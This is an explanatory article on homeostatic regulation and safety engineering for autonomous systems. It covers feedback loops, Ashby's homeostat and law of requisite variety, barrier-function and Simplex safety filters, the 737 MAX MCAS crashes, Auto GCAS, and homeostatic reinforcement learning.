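# Homeostatic control, exhaustive responses and threshold shutdown in autonomous systems

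## What is homeostatic regulation?

Homeostatic regulation is the process by which an animal or a machine keeps certain quantities within limits while conditions around it change. A mammal keeps its body temperature near 37 °C in snow and in desert heat, and a thermostat with a heater does something similar for a room. The term comes from physiology, and most of the mathematics comes from engineering. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, combined the two fields in the 1940s and 1950s. More recently, some researchers have proposed AI agents that keep several quantities near their targets instead of maximising one.

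Designers can use homeostatic regulation to keep an autonomous system safe, but they rarely use it alone. They also limit what the controller can do, write down a response to every situation in advance, and stop the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. All four methods rest on a few older ideas about feedback, delay and the number of different responses a regulator has available.

### Cannon and the steady states of the body

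The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926. He was building on the work of the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who argued in 1878 that birds and mammals can lead a "free and independent life" because the fluid around their tissues stays suitable for those tissues in any weather. The body is an open system, constantly disturbed by heat, food, thirst and injury, so Cannon reasoned that if its blood stays much the same from day to day, something must be keeping it that way.

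Cannon meant something looser than a thermostat. He chose the Greek root for "similar" rather than the one for "same" to allow for variation, and he described ranges. Bechtel and Bich return to his figures in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024). Normal human body temperature varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day. A fall to 24 °C is not necessarily fatal, though it is far too low for any activity, and a temperature that stays at 42–43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. Blood glucose normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre, and when it reaches the top of that range, some of the surplus flows into connective tissue under the skin and around the muscles. Cannon had already noted in 1925 that some variables drift between limits, and that the body uses its more elaborate mechanisms only when a variable passes one of those limits.

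Textbooks define homeostatic regulation more narrowly, as negative feedback that holds a variable at a fixed value. Bechtel and Bich trace this definition to the cyberneticists and list the cases that later physiologists have raised against it. During a fever, the body shivers to reach a higher temperature and then maintains it. A hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but at a lower level. Most physiological variables follow a daily rhythm, so the body prepares for morning before it comes. In 1988, Sterling and Eyer proposed replacing homeostasis with "allostasis", meaning stability through change. Romanovsky doubts that the brain region usually credited with comparing body temperature to a reference value does so, and suggests that several independent loops may balance out instead.

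Bechtel and Bich reply that Bernard and Cannon cared about keeping conditions fit for the organism's activities, and that this broader idea covers all these cases. The dispute matters less for a machine, because its designer puts the reference value in a known place. But in machines as in organisms, the safe range of a variable (the values within which the system neither suffers nor causes harm) is distinct from the value at which a regulator holds it, and a good value for one situation may be bad for the next.

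### The feedback loop

A negative feedback loop has three parts. A sensor measures the variable. A comparator subtracts the measurement from the set point, the value the regulator is meant to maintain, to get the error. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or muscle, then changes the variable to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Ktesibios of Alexandria built such a loop into a water clock in the second century BCE, using a float that opened a valve when the water level dropped. If the actuator's change increases the error instead, the feedback is positive, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

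The battery of an electric car makes a good worked example because both cold and heat cause trouble. Clemens (2023), in *Keeping an Electric Vehicle Batteries Systems Cool*, puts the limits at 15 and 35 °C, and Wevolver's *Battery Thermal Management for EV Battery Packs* (2026) gives the same range for best performance. Below it the chemical reactions are sluggish and the battery delivers less power; well above it the cells degrade. Pesaran, in *Battery Pack Thermal Design*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, treats the temperature as a balance between the heat that the cells generate and the heat that leaves them. For a simplified pack with a cooler, that comes to

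$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - P$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $Q$ the heat that the cells release each second, $P$ the heat that the cooler removes each second, and $C$ the heat it takes to warm the pack by one degree. Suppose that $C$ is 300 kilojoules per degree, that hard driving releases 3 kilowatts, that the cooler can remove at most 5 kilowatts, and that no heat escapes any other way. (These figures are illustrative.) With the cooler off, the pack warms by 0.6 °C a minute and goes from 25 to 35 °C in about 17 minutes.

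If the cooler works in proportion to the error, with a set point of 25 °C and 500 watts of cooling for each degree above it, it removes 500 watts at 26 °C and 2 kilowatts at 29 °C. The pack keeps warming, more and more slowly, until cooling matches heating at 31 °C, where 6 degrees of error produce 3 kilowatts of cooling. The temperature therefore settles inside the safe range but stays above the set point. This is a general weakness of proportional control, because the controller can only sustain a steady effort if there is a steady error. Doubling the response to 1,000 watts per degree halves the error to 3 degrees.

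Engineers usually remove the leftover error with a second term, which adds up the error over time. As long as the pack stays above 25 °C, the sum and the cooling keep growing, and both can settle only when the error is zero. A third term responds to how fast the error is changing. Together, the three terms make a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, some version of which is used in the great majority of industrial control loops. The proportional term has the same form as the equation the physiologist Hammel wrote in 1965 for body temperature control, in which the metabolic response is proportional to the gap between the brain's temperature and its set point.

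The loop regulates only what its sensor measures. Pesaran describes an air-cooled module of six cells, each releasing 5 watts, in air at 25 °C. The temperature differed between the top, middle and bottom, and settled at 54 °C at the top. A sensor near the bottom could register an acceptable temperature while cells at the top aged fast. This is one reason Pesaran says a designer has to know the acceptable temperature difference between cells as well as the acceptable temperature range.

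### Delay, overshoot and switching

A stronger response leaves a smaller error, but delay limits how strong the response should be. For example, if cold coolant takes two minutes to travel from the cooler to the cells, the cooling at any moment depends on the temperature two minutes earlier.

At 500 watts per degree the two-minute delay hardly matters, because the loop takes about ten minutes to do most of its correcting. At 2,000 watts per degree the loop corrects four times faster, so a two-minute-old reading is badly out of date. The pack overshoots, warming past the temperature at which heating and cooling balance, and the strong cooling this triggers continues after the temperature has come back down. The temperature swings above and below the balance point a few times before it settles. At 4,000 watts per degree each swing is larger than the one before, until the cooler's limits cap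 them. For a simple loop of this type, the behavior depends on the response strength times the delay, divided by $C$. Swings appear when that number passes about 0.37 and grow without limit when it passes about 1.57. The three settings give 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6.

One remedy is to act before the error appears, which engineers call feedforward control. A controller that measures the current drawn by the motor can start cooling the battery cells before they warm up, much as the body prepares for the morning. This requires a good model of how current turns into heat. If the model is wrong, the correction is the wrong size or comes at the wrong time, so designers generally also keep a feedback loop.

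Many cheap coolers cannot vary their power and only switch on or off. With a single limit at 25 °C, our pack would warm at 0.6 °C a minute with the cooler off and cool at 0.4 °C a minute with it on, so the two-minute delay would make its temperature swing between 24.2 °C and 26.2 °C. This controls the temperature fairly well, but a sensor reading that flickers by a tenth of a degree around 25 °C can switch the compressor on and off many times within a minute, which wears it out.

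Hysteresis prevents this by using one limit for switching on and another for switching off. If the cooler starts at 30 °C and stops at 24 °C, a flicker of a tenth of a degree can no longer undo a switch. With the delay included, the pack now moves between 23.2 and 31.2 °C in a cycle of about 33 minutes. This swing is wider than before but stays within the safe range of 15 to 35 °C. The temperature alone no longer determines whether the cooler is on. At 27 °C, it may be on or off, depending on which limit the pack crossed last.

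### Essential variables and the homeostat

Ordinary feedback works only if someone has connected the loop the right way round and it stays that way. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, wanted to know how an animal copes when this condition isn't met.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) first defines survival, using the example of a mouse that meets a cat. Of all the states the mouse could be in, some count as "living mouse", and the mouse survives if it ends up in one of them. Its posture may change, and it may even lose an ear, but certain essential variables must stay within physiological limits. A regulator is anything that protects those variables from disturbances in the world. It can be passive, like a tortoise's shell, or active, like the skill of a fencer who wears no armour and must see each thrust coming.

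On this account, a good regulator blocks information about disturbances. Ashby compared the temperature records of two water baths after a day of the same disturbances, and the better bath was the one whose record showed no trace of what had happened outside it. This makes faults harder for a supervisor to notice. If the battery's controller includes the term that removes leftover error, and a failing cell slowly raises the heat from 3 to 4.9 kilowatts, the temperature stays almost flat at 25 °C. The only sign of trouble is the power that the cooler draws, and above 5 kilowatts of heat the cooler can't keep up. At 8 kilowatts, with the cooler at its limit, the pack warms as fast as it would under a normal load with no cooler. A supervisor therefore needs a record of the regulator's effort as well as of the temperature.

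Ashby built the homeostat, completed in 1948, to study the harder problem. *Design for a Brain* describes it as four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A magnet that swings away from its central position produces a current proportional to its deviation, and that current pushes the magnets of the other three units. Two settings on each connection fix the direction and strength of the push. With some combinations of settings, displaced magnets return to the centre, which is ordinary negative feedback, while with others they keep moving away from it.

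The machine was unusual because each unit had a stepping switch. When a magnet swung out to about 45°, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, which gave the unit's connections new values from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still far out, the switch moved again. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand on a single unit that was feeding back into itself. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new value happened to make the unit stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three new settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another test he tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, switched to new settings and settled down. When he removed the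 fibre it became unstable again, because the new settings were stable only with the fibre in place.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable, and his best illustration is an autopilot with its ailerons connected in reverse. With this fault, an ordinary autopilot responds to a small roll by making it worse, and keeps doing so. An ultrastable autopilot also pushes the wrong way, but only until the roll reaches the limit at which its connections start to change. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as a regulator for ordinary disturbances that can reorganise itself when a different type of disturbance arrives. A gust is an ordinary disturbance, while reversing the ailerons is a different type because it changes how the aircraft responds to its controls.

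Each new setting is random and no more likely to work than the last, so recovery time depends on chance, and the system behaves wrongly until it recovers. Ashby saw that the limit that triggers the rewiring must lie well inside the limit at which the organism dies. A magnet can swing to 45° repeatedly without harm, but an aircraft near the ground may crash before it has tried three failed settings.

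### The law of requisite variety

Rewiring helps only if some available setting works, so a regulator needs enough different responses. Ashby used a game to work out how many. One player picks a disturbance, which is a row in a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome.

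The battery fits this game if its cooler has three settings: off, 2 kilowatts and 4 kilowatts. The table shows the remaining heat in kilowatts, with the best available choice in bold.

| Heat released | Cooler off | Cooler at 2 kW | Cooler at 4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | **0** | −2 | −4 |
| 1 kW | **+1** | −1 | −3 |
| 2 kW | +2 | **0** | −2 |
| 3 kW | +3 | **+1** | −1 |
| 4 kW | +4 | +2 | **0** |
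| 5 kW | +5 | +3 | **+1** |

With six disturbances and three responses, the best the cooler can do is to reduce six outcomes to two. Cleverer software will not get it down to one. To hold the balance at exactly zero in every row, the cooler would need six settings. In general, with $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below $r/c$. If one measures variety by its logarithm, this becomes

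$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

where $V_O$ is the variety of the outcomes, $V_D$ that of the disturbances and $V_R$ that of the responses. This is the law of requisite variety, and Ashby's slogan for it was that "only variety can destroy variety".

Ashby insisted that the law is arithmetic about tables, so no new invention can overturn it. It sets a floor but does not guarantee that any regulator will reach it. A cooler with a hundred settings can still let the battery overheat if its rule for choosing among them is bad. The floor also drops when the system absorbs some disturbances unaided. A ten-second burst of acceleration barely warms a heavy pack, so many different bursts lead to much the same temperature and the cooler need not distinguish between them. Aiming for a safe range instead of an exact value also reduces the number of settings needed. If a surplus of 1 kilowatt is tolerable for the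 length of a journey, the three settings in the table are enough.

In the game the regulator sees the disturbance before it responds, but that information is often limited. Ashby pointed out that a regulator can never remove more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. If gusts, traffic and shoals together present more than that, the ship cannot respond to them all. A thermostat has the further disadvantage that it detects extra heat only through a rise in the temperature it should be holding constant, so some error always gets through.

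### Four methods and what each has to know

Continuous regulation, the method described so far, requires little information about the system. The battery's controller needs a sensor in the right place, a set point, the direction in which the cooler moves the temperature, and a rough figure for the delay. It does not need information about why the cells are hot. Conant and Ashby later argued that a regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates, but they used "model" broadly, to mean roughly that the regulator's actions have to correspond to the states of the system. A proportional controller's model of a battery is little more than a rule that a hotter battery needs more cooling.

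A bounded controller has a limit on the size, rate or total effect of its outputs, whatever it computes. Suppose the pack also has a heater for cold mornings, and a separate device cuts the heater off after it has delivered 3,000 kilojoules. Even if the controller's software fails and never turns the heater off, the heater can warm the pack by at most 10 °C, from 15 to 25 °C. The designer can rely on this limit without knowing anything about the software, but must know the pack's heat capacity, its starting temperature, and whether anything else could be heating it at the same time.

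With exhaustive responses, the specification defines what the system does for every possible input, including a missing or invalid one. A temperature reading can be 28 °C, but it can also be absent, stuck at the same value for an hour, or −60 °C because a wire has broken. A controller with no rule for the broken wire may treat the battery pack as extremely cold and switch the heater on. The designer therefore needs a complete list of possible inputs. Making that list requires knowledge of sensors, wires and software more than of batteries, although choosing a good response to each item also requires knowledge of the battery.

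A threshold trip stops or disconnects the system when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, for example by opening the contacts that connect the battery pack to the motor. It needs no set point and does not have to respond to anything below the limit. Its designer has to know where harm begins and how far the temperature can climb before the disconnection takes effect. The designer also needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A disconnected battery is normally a safe state for a parked car, but it may not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

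## How can an unproven controller be kept within a safe range?

Many of the most capable controllers for cars and robots are neural networks, and nobody can yet prove what a large network will do in every situation. Engineers often leave such a controller unchanged and put a simpler safeguard between it and the machine. The safeguard may limit the controller's output, correct its commands, or switch to a fallback controller. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the safeguard checks the controller while the system runs.

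### Limits on size, rate and total effect

Limits on the size and rate of change of a controller's output slow the effect of a fault, but they don't limit the total effect. Suppose a cruise control may accelerate a car by at most 1 m/s², and may change that acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² each second. If its software fails and commands full throttle, the car gains only 1 m/s in the first two seconds, which gives the driver time to react. But it then gains another 1 m/s every second, and after 20 seconds it is going 19 m/s faster. The designer therefore also needs a limit on the total, like the device that cuts off the battery heater in the previous section.

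An output limit can also disrupt the controller itself. The cooler in the same battery pack can remove at most 5 kilowatts. Its controller now adds 500 watts of cooling for each degree above 25 °C, plus 100 watts for each degree-minute of accumulated error. At first the cells release 5 kilowatts and the pack holds steady at 25 °C, with the cooler at its limit. A long hill then raises the heat to 8 kilowatts for ten minutes, and the pack warms to 31 °C. After the hill the heat drops to 3 kilowatts, and 15 minutes later the pack is back at 25 °C.

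The cooler should reduce its power at this point, but the sum has been growing for 25 minutes and now calls for 7.5 kilowatts more than the cooler can deliver. The cooler therefore runs at full power for another 15 minutes, and the pack falls to about 18.5 °C before it starts to recover. This growth of the sum while the output is at its limit is called integral windup. The usual cure is to stop adding to the sum during that time, and in this example the pack then falls only to about 23 °C. Windup can also happen when a safety layer overrides a controller that has no record of the override. The error persists, the sum grows, and the controller's first command after it regains control may be bad.

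### Safe sets and barrier functions

Output limits do not change with the state of the machine. A better limit depends on the situation, because full throttle is harmless on an empty road but dangerous 30 metres behind a stopped lorry.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres first, so it needs 50. If the car is 30 metres from a stationary lorry at that speed, no controller can stop it in time. The boundary of the safe range must therefore lie well before the point of collision, and further back at higher speeds.

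Control theorists describe this with a forward-invariant safe set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once it starts inside. Leaving out the half-second delay to keep the algebra short, the car's reserve is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $d$ is the gap to the lorry, $v$ the speed and $b$ the hardest braking available. The safe set is every state in which $h$ is zero or more. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, everywhere in the set, the controller has some available command that satisfies

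$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

with $\alpha$ a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the reserve may shrink, but each second only by a limited fraction of what is left. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a reserve of 20 metres may shrink at 10 m/s and a reserve of 2 metres at 1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all, so the car cannot cross the boundary.

For the car, the condition becomes a ceiling on the acceleration $a$:

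$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

| Gap at 20 m/s | Reserve $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The ceiling never falls below −5 m/s², which the brakes can deliver, so there is always a permitted command. If the main controller commands +1 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres, the filter changes it to −2.5, the nearest permitted value. If the main controller is already braking at 4 m/s², the filter does not change the command. With several actuators and limits, finding the nearest permitted command requires solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter solves this problem at each state and changes the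 command only when safety requires it.

The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, which is why the method suits a neural network, but it does depend on $b$. If rain halves the grip, the braking distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 80 metres, and the car needs 90 metres to stop, including the delay. A car that begins to stop at 50 metres, as the dry-road figures allow, is still going 14 m/s when it reaches the lorry. The filter still computes an adequate reserve because its formula contains the old value of $b$.

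A designer can assume the worst grip at all times and keep 90 metres even on dry roads. If the car instead estimates the grip as it drives, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) uses the change from dry to slippery road as an example of a transition that a single model may detect late. It proposes separate models, each validated for stated conditions, and a monitor that reports when none of them fits. It is a position paper and leaves empirical validation as a separate task.

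### Safe but stuck, or safe but shaking

A barrier filter guarantees only that the system stays in the safe set. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, studied about the simplest possible case: two state variables, one straight-line limit and a main controller that is stable without the filter. Even there, the filter can make the system oscillate or drift ever further from its target without breaking the limit. For some settings, the filter creates a new equilibrium on the boundary, and whether the system reaches its target depends on where it starts. One remedy is to design the main controller so that the filter never needs to intervene. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions* derives such a controller for one class of linear systems, but this option isn't available to a designer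 who is given a neural network as the main controller.

Sensor noise can also cause chattering, in which the filter's correction flickers on and off near the boundary, much like a cooler with a single switching limit. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance among the risks for ground vehicles and walking robots.

In that paper's test, smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter eliminated the chattering but also the protection. No run stayed safe, and the system overshot the boundary by 176 metres on average. The smoothing had removed the current command from the inequality that the filter checks, so the filter could not influence the machine. The paper's own method builds a memory of recent states into the barrier function and keeps the command in the inequality. It gives much smoother control, but smoothing always adds some lag.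 With one poorly chosen setting and a safety buffer of 5 centimetres, the lag carried the system over the boundary in 8% of runs and made the chattering worse.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a different arrangement in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In his Simplex architecture, the main controller's commands take effect unchanged until a decision module switches control to a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified.

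Before building the system, the designers work out the fallback's recoverable region, which is the set of all states from which the fallback can bring the system back to normal while keeping it in the safe set. The system then repeats a short cycle.

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this command will lead to.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region, the command goes through.
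4. If it isn't, the fallback takes over from the present state, which is still recoverable.
5. The main controller gets control back once the system is well inside the region, with hysteresis to prevent rapid switching.

The safety argument works one step at a time. If the present state is recoverable, then either the next state is too, or the fallback is already in control. The argument holds whatever the main controller does, provided the fallback is safe in the circumstances.

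The decision module has to switch to the fallback early because the machine keeps moving between checks. Suppose the module checks a car every tenth of a second, and the car is 52 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. If the main controller holds its speed, the gap at the next check will be 50 metres, exactly what the fallback needs to stop the car. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, the gap will be just under 50 metres, but the car will be moving slightly faster and will need more than 51 metres to stop. The module must reject that command now, even though the car could still stop with 2 metres to spare.

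In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead a system must look to keep a wheeled delivery robot within 1 metre of its path when the main controller fails. They caused the failure by reversing the controller's steering. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs. They then tested a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, followed by the real robot on circular paths.

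| Prediction horizon | Largest deviation, simulator with slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the longest horizon kept the real robot within its limit in every configuration, though each configuration met only a handful of faults. The proof was correct for the equations but off by more than a factor of ten for the robot, so the working margin came from testing. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding slip and actuator delay to the verification so that engineers no longer have to tune the horizon by hand.

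In another test, with a horizon of 0.6 seconds, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove an urban test track. Over three runs the fallback intervened about once per run, for around a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average, and 4 at most, of each 50-millisecond control period. Barrier filters can be harder to fit into a fixed time slot. According to the same paper, the optimisation problem for some machines is no longer a simple quadratic program, and the filter may not find an answer in time.

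### Excessive caution and shared inputs

A fallback that takes over too readily makes the system safe but nearly useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues measured this with a simulated self-driving car in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). A neural network drove the car, and a simple lidar-based detector with a proven minimum performance braked for any obstacle the network missed. When the missed obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the network alone, but never with the detector added.

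When the obstacle stood in the next lane, the network alone completed all ten routes. The version with the detector completed one, because it made emergency stops for things that were not in the way. Bansal and colleagues then gave the safety layer the network's lane markings, so that it merely released the throttle for obstacles in a neighbouring lane instead of making an emergency stop. This version completed seven of the ten routes, still without a collision. The test ended a run at any full stop, so it probably overstates how much a stop would hinder a real car, which could set off again.

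The safety layer exists to catch the network's errors, but it can still use some of the network's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles holds if that output is independent of obstacle detection. The guarantee fails if the safety layer takes data from a step that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault can then make both miss an obstacle. If a fault had a 50% chance of passing along each of the two links involved, the probability of an unsafe action would rise from zero to 25%.

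However, this independence is partly assumed. In the driving tests, one network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, and the evaluation assumes that no sensor fails, the lane markings are correct and obstacles stand still. Spotorno and colleagues argue that separately validated parts of any modular system are not independent if they share sensors, preprocessing or hardware, and that someone has to analyse those shared parts.

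A safe set can also leave out conditions that matter to the mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or driving through a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road departures detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73% and detected faults in 59% of runs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. The omission matters in these newer designs because the models help with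 planning, and a planning mistake can occur without a collision.

### MCAS: a limit on each action but not on the total

A function with bounded outputs contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

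Each command was limited to 0.6 degrees in the original design and 2.5 degrees later, according to *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a news account based on an advance copy of the Indonesian accident report. The pilots could stop or reverse a command with the trim switches on the control wheel. But KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that using the switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new nose-down command. The designers had assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time.

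According to KNKT's description of the tail, a stabilizer lined up with the fuselage has 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel left. Two full commands of 2.5 degrees, with no correction in between, are therefore enough to use it all.

The repeat would have mattered less if the measurement had been reliable. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor was faulty and read too high, MCAS responded as if the aircraft were in a stall that never ended. Comparing the two sensors would at least have revealed the disagreement. Boeing had specified a cockpit alert for this, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air was not one of them.

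On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cuts off any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling up.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered the fault on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The aircraft kept pitching down, and the first officer said it was too heavy to hold back. The captain switched off the electric trim motor. When he switched it back on, the nose dropped again, so he left it off and the crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. In Simplex terms, the captain acted as the decision module and manual trim was the fallback. After landing, the crew returned the switches to normal, and the captain's log entry mentioned neither the switches nor the runaway trim.

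The next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning. AirInsight counts 26 MCAS activations on that flight, with the captain repeatedly trimming the nose back up. About 13 minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's judgement that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations, turned out to be incorrect". Boeing had analysed a single bounded push, assuming that pilots would react within three seconds and correct it promptly, but its hazard assessment had not considered repeated false activations.

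An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the Ethiopian final report, which gives repeated MCAS inputs from a false sensor reading as the most probable cause. US investigators at the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor.

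Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB thought the Ethiopian Airlines crew could have recovered by properly following existing procedures. The French investigators at BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but wanted more attention to the crew's performance before it activated. The Denpasar flight partly supports the NTSB, since its crew regained control. But a design that is safe only if the crew diagnoses the fault in time makes the crew part of the safety system, and Boeing's hazard assessment had overestimated how quickly crews would respond.

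The redesign addressed both weaknesses. MCAS now compares the two sensors before it acts, according to Boeing, as quoted in World of Aviation. It also acts only once for each high-angle event, and its total movement of the stabilizer is limited so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column alone.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also moves the controls without the pilot's approval, but its record is very different. It entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014 and is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or become too focused on a target. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited it with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots.

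An aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system works much like Simplex, with the pilot as the unproven main controller. The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares it with a stored terrain map. The system doesn't intervene while the predicted path clears the ground by a set margin. When the path no longer does, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time.

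Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. They chose this order because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up during a deliberate low pass could ruin an attack or cause an accident, and pilots would soon switch it off. The designers therefore set it to activate only after an alert pilot, even an aggressive one, would normally have pulled up. This leaves a margin of only a second or two.

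The simulated car with the lidar detector braked for anything that might be a threat and rarely finished its route. Auto GCAS can wait because engineers know precisely how an F-16 pulls up, and because the ground does not move. The rule against nuisance activation makes it trigger late, which leaves little room for an error in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its own position, and some dives are too steep or begin too low for any recovery. Under the first requirement, the computer does not intervene if it finds its own data invalid, which is the right choice when the pilot is awake but leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected.

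## Is an AI agent safer with targets to hold than with a quantity to maximise?

The safeguards in the previous section restrict a controller's commands. Another option is to change its goal. An agent whose score rises with everything it produces always has a reason to produce more. A homeostatic agent's score depends on how close several variables are to their set points, so the score falls when a variable is too high as well as when it is too low.

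Giving an agent set points to hold, instead of a quantity to maximise, removes one reason for extreme behaviour. But the agent may still search just as hard for ways to reach them, and most disagreement about the idea concerns that search.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Normally the designer has to supply the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the needs of the body, because they wanted to explain how animals learn to look after themselves. They first define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points:

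$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current value of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $m$ and $n$ control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an action is the fall in drive it causes, $D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

Suppose an animal's food and water reserves both have a set point of 100 and now stand at 94 and 92. With $m$ and $n$ both equal to 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, which is 10. Eating 6 units of food lowers it to 8, for a reward of 2. Drinking 8 units of water instead lowers it to 6, for a reward of 4. Eating 20 units of food instead overshoots the set point and raises the drive to 16.1, for a reward of −6.1.

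Other exponents fit animals better, because food should be worth more to a hungrier animal. When $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and only one variable is away from its set point, the drive is the square of that variable's deviation. Reducing the deviation from 10 to 9 then gives a reward of 19, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives only 3.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided it discounts rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. A homeostatic agent is therefore still a maximiser, but the quantity it maximises has a peak.

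Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. Suppose the drive starts at 10, and one plan takes it straight to zero while another raises it to 60 and then brings it to zero. Both plans earn 10 in total, even if a drive of 60 would kill the animal. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the first plan still earns 10 but the second earns −50 + 54 = 4. If a designer copied the reward but left out the discounting, a temporary disaster would not lower the agent's total reward, as long as the agent repaired it by the end.

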